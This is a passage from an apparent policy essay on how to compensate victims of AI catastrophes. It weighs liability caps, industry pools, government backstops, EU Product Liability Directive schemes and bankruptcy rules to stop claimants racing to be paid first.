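Suppose Anthropic owed victims $60 billion. It could pay them in full if even half of the $146.6 billion of liquidity it had in September 2026 were available. If liability were capped at $16.3 billion, the amount of the nuclear cap, victims would receive 27 cents on the dollar even if the company could pay in full, and its shareholders would keep the difference.

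Another reason for special liability rules, according to Trout and colleagues, is that insurers can price a risk more easily when the law makes clear who is liable. Lawmakers can make one company responsible without limiting what it owes. They can also cap what each of the other members owes, so that those members can plan for the cost, while leaving the responsible developer liable for everything it has.

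### What taxpayers might owe

A government that backs the pool can borrow more than any developer and can still pay after a shock has left the industry without money. The Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that a government backstop has the most capacity to cover extreme losses but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no large AI disaster has yet forced a decision.

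Critics of Price-Anderson call it a subsidy, because reactor owners pay nothing for protection against losses above the cap. Trout and colleagues reply that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. But an insurer of rare disasters usually makes money until the first disaster, so that income is little guide to the eventual cost. Trout and colleagues are more critical of the terrorism programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy, and they cite evidence that it has led to less care.

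They also argue that the government is exposed anyway, because voters would expect it to help after an AI catastrophe. If so, it is better off agreeing terms beforehand, while it can still demand premiums, security measures and access to safety information. This is persuasive as long as the government charges for the risk. It can recover the money from the industry afterwards only if enough of the industry is left to pay.

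### What European Union law allows

Article 8(5) of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive allows member states to compensate injured people who would otherwise receive nothing because nobody is liable under the directive, or because those who are liable are insolvent or no longer exist. States may use existing schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, preferably without public money. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

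In one existing scheme, Swedish drug companies have financed insurance for patients injured by medicines since 1978. A country could set up a similar scheme for AI and charge every company that sells AI services there, so American developers with European customers would have to contribute too.

But the provision is optional, and no member state appears to have created a scheme for AI victims under it. The directive sets no rules for how much a scheme should pay, how to divide the bill among developers, or what to do if the scheme runs short of money. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. In the running example, the injured person might qualify, but the hacked firm and the hospital would not.

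### When would claimants stop racing?

Claimants have no reason to race for a share if they know that the pool will pay every valid claim in full. The small developer's victims are $9 million short. Four frontier developers, contributing in the same proportions as before, could cover this by paying $3.6 million, $2.7 million, $1.8 million and $0.9 million, a negligible expense for each of them.

A pool could most easily end the race after small failures, but the main proposals leave those to ordinary insurance. Friedman's scheme is for catastrophes that frontier developers cause, so it would not apply to them. Large developers would also object to guaranteeing hundreds of small ones they cannot supervise, and the pool would probably have to make those small developers buy insurance first.

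Even a pool with enough money must pay promptly. If it waits until the developer has exhausted its assets, someone has to decide when that has happened, and a bankruptcy can take years. Insurance guaranty associations avoid most of this delay because they start paying once a court has ordered the failed insurer into liquidation, and then file their own claims in the liquidation. An AI pool could similarly pay the three victims their $12 million straight away, take over their claims against the developer's $3 million, and wait for the bankruptcy to finish.

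If the pool might not cover every claim, claimants will race to be paid first unless the law stops them. Even if one court hears all the lawsuits, claimants can still compete for the earliest trial date. If the law divides only the pool, they would still race for the developer's own assets, just as they would if it divided only an insurance policy.

Price-Anderson largely avoids this second race through its cap. Victims cannot pursue the reactor's owner for more than the two layers provide, so they cannot claim its other assets. The fund also covers suppliers that share the blame, so someone who sues the maker of a faulty valve draws on the same money under the same cap.

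An AI law without a cap would have to put the pool and the developer's assets under the same court. The simplest way is to begin a bankruptcy case as soon as the pool seems likely to run short, halt separate lawsuits against the developer, and divide both sums under one plan. The law would also need to name the court in advance because, unlike a nuclear accident, which happens in one place, an AI model can harm people in every state on the same day. Claimants abroad could still sue in their own courts, though denying pool payments to anyone who did so could discourage this.

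The law should also define a single incident. If a faulty model causes harm for six months through thousands of customers, a court might see one incident or thousands. Under a scheme that limits payments for each incident, the number of incidents would determine how much money was available. Claimants would also have a new reason to hurry, because those who persuaded a court that their losses were a separate incident would not have to share the money for it with other victims.
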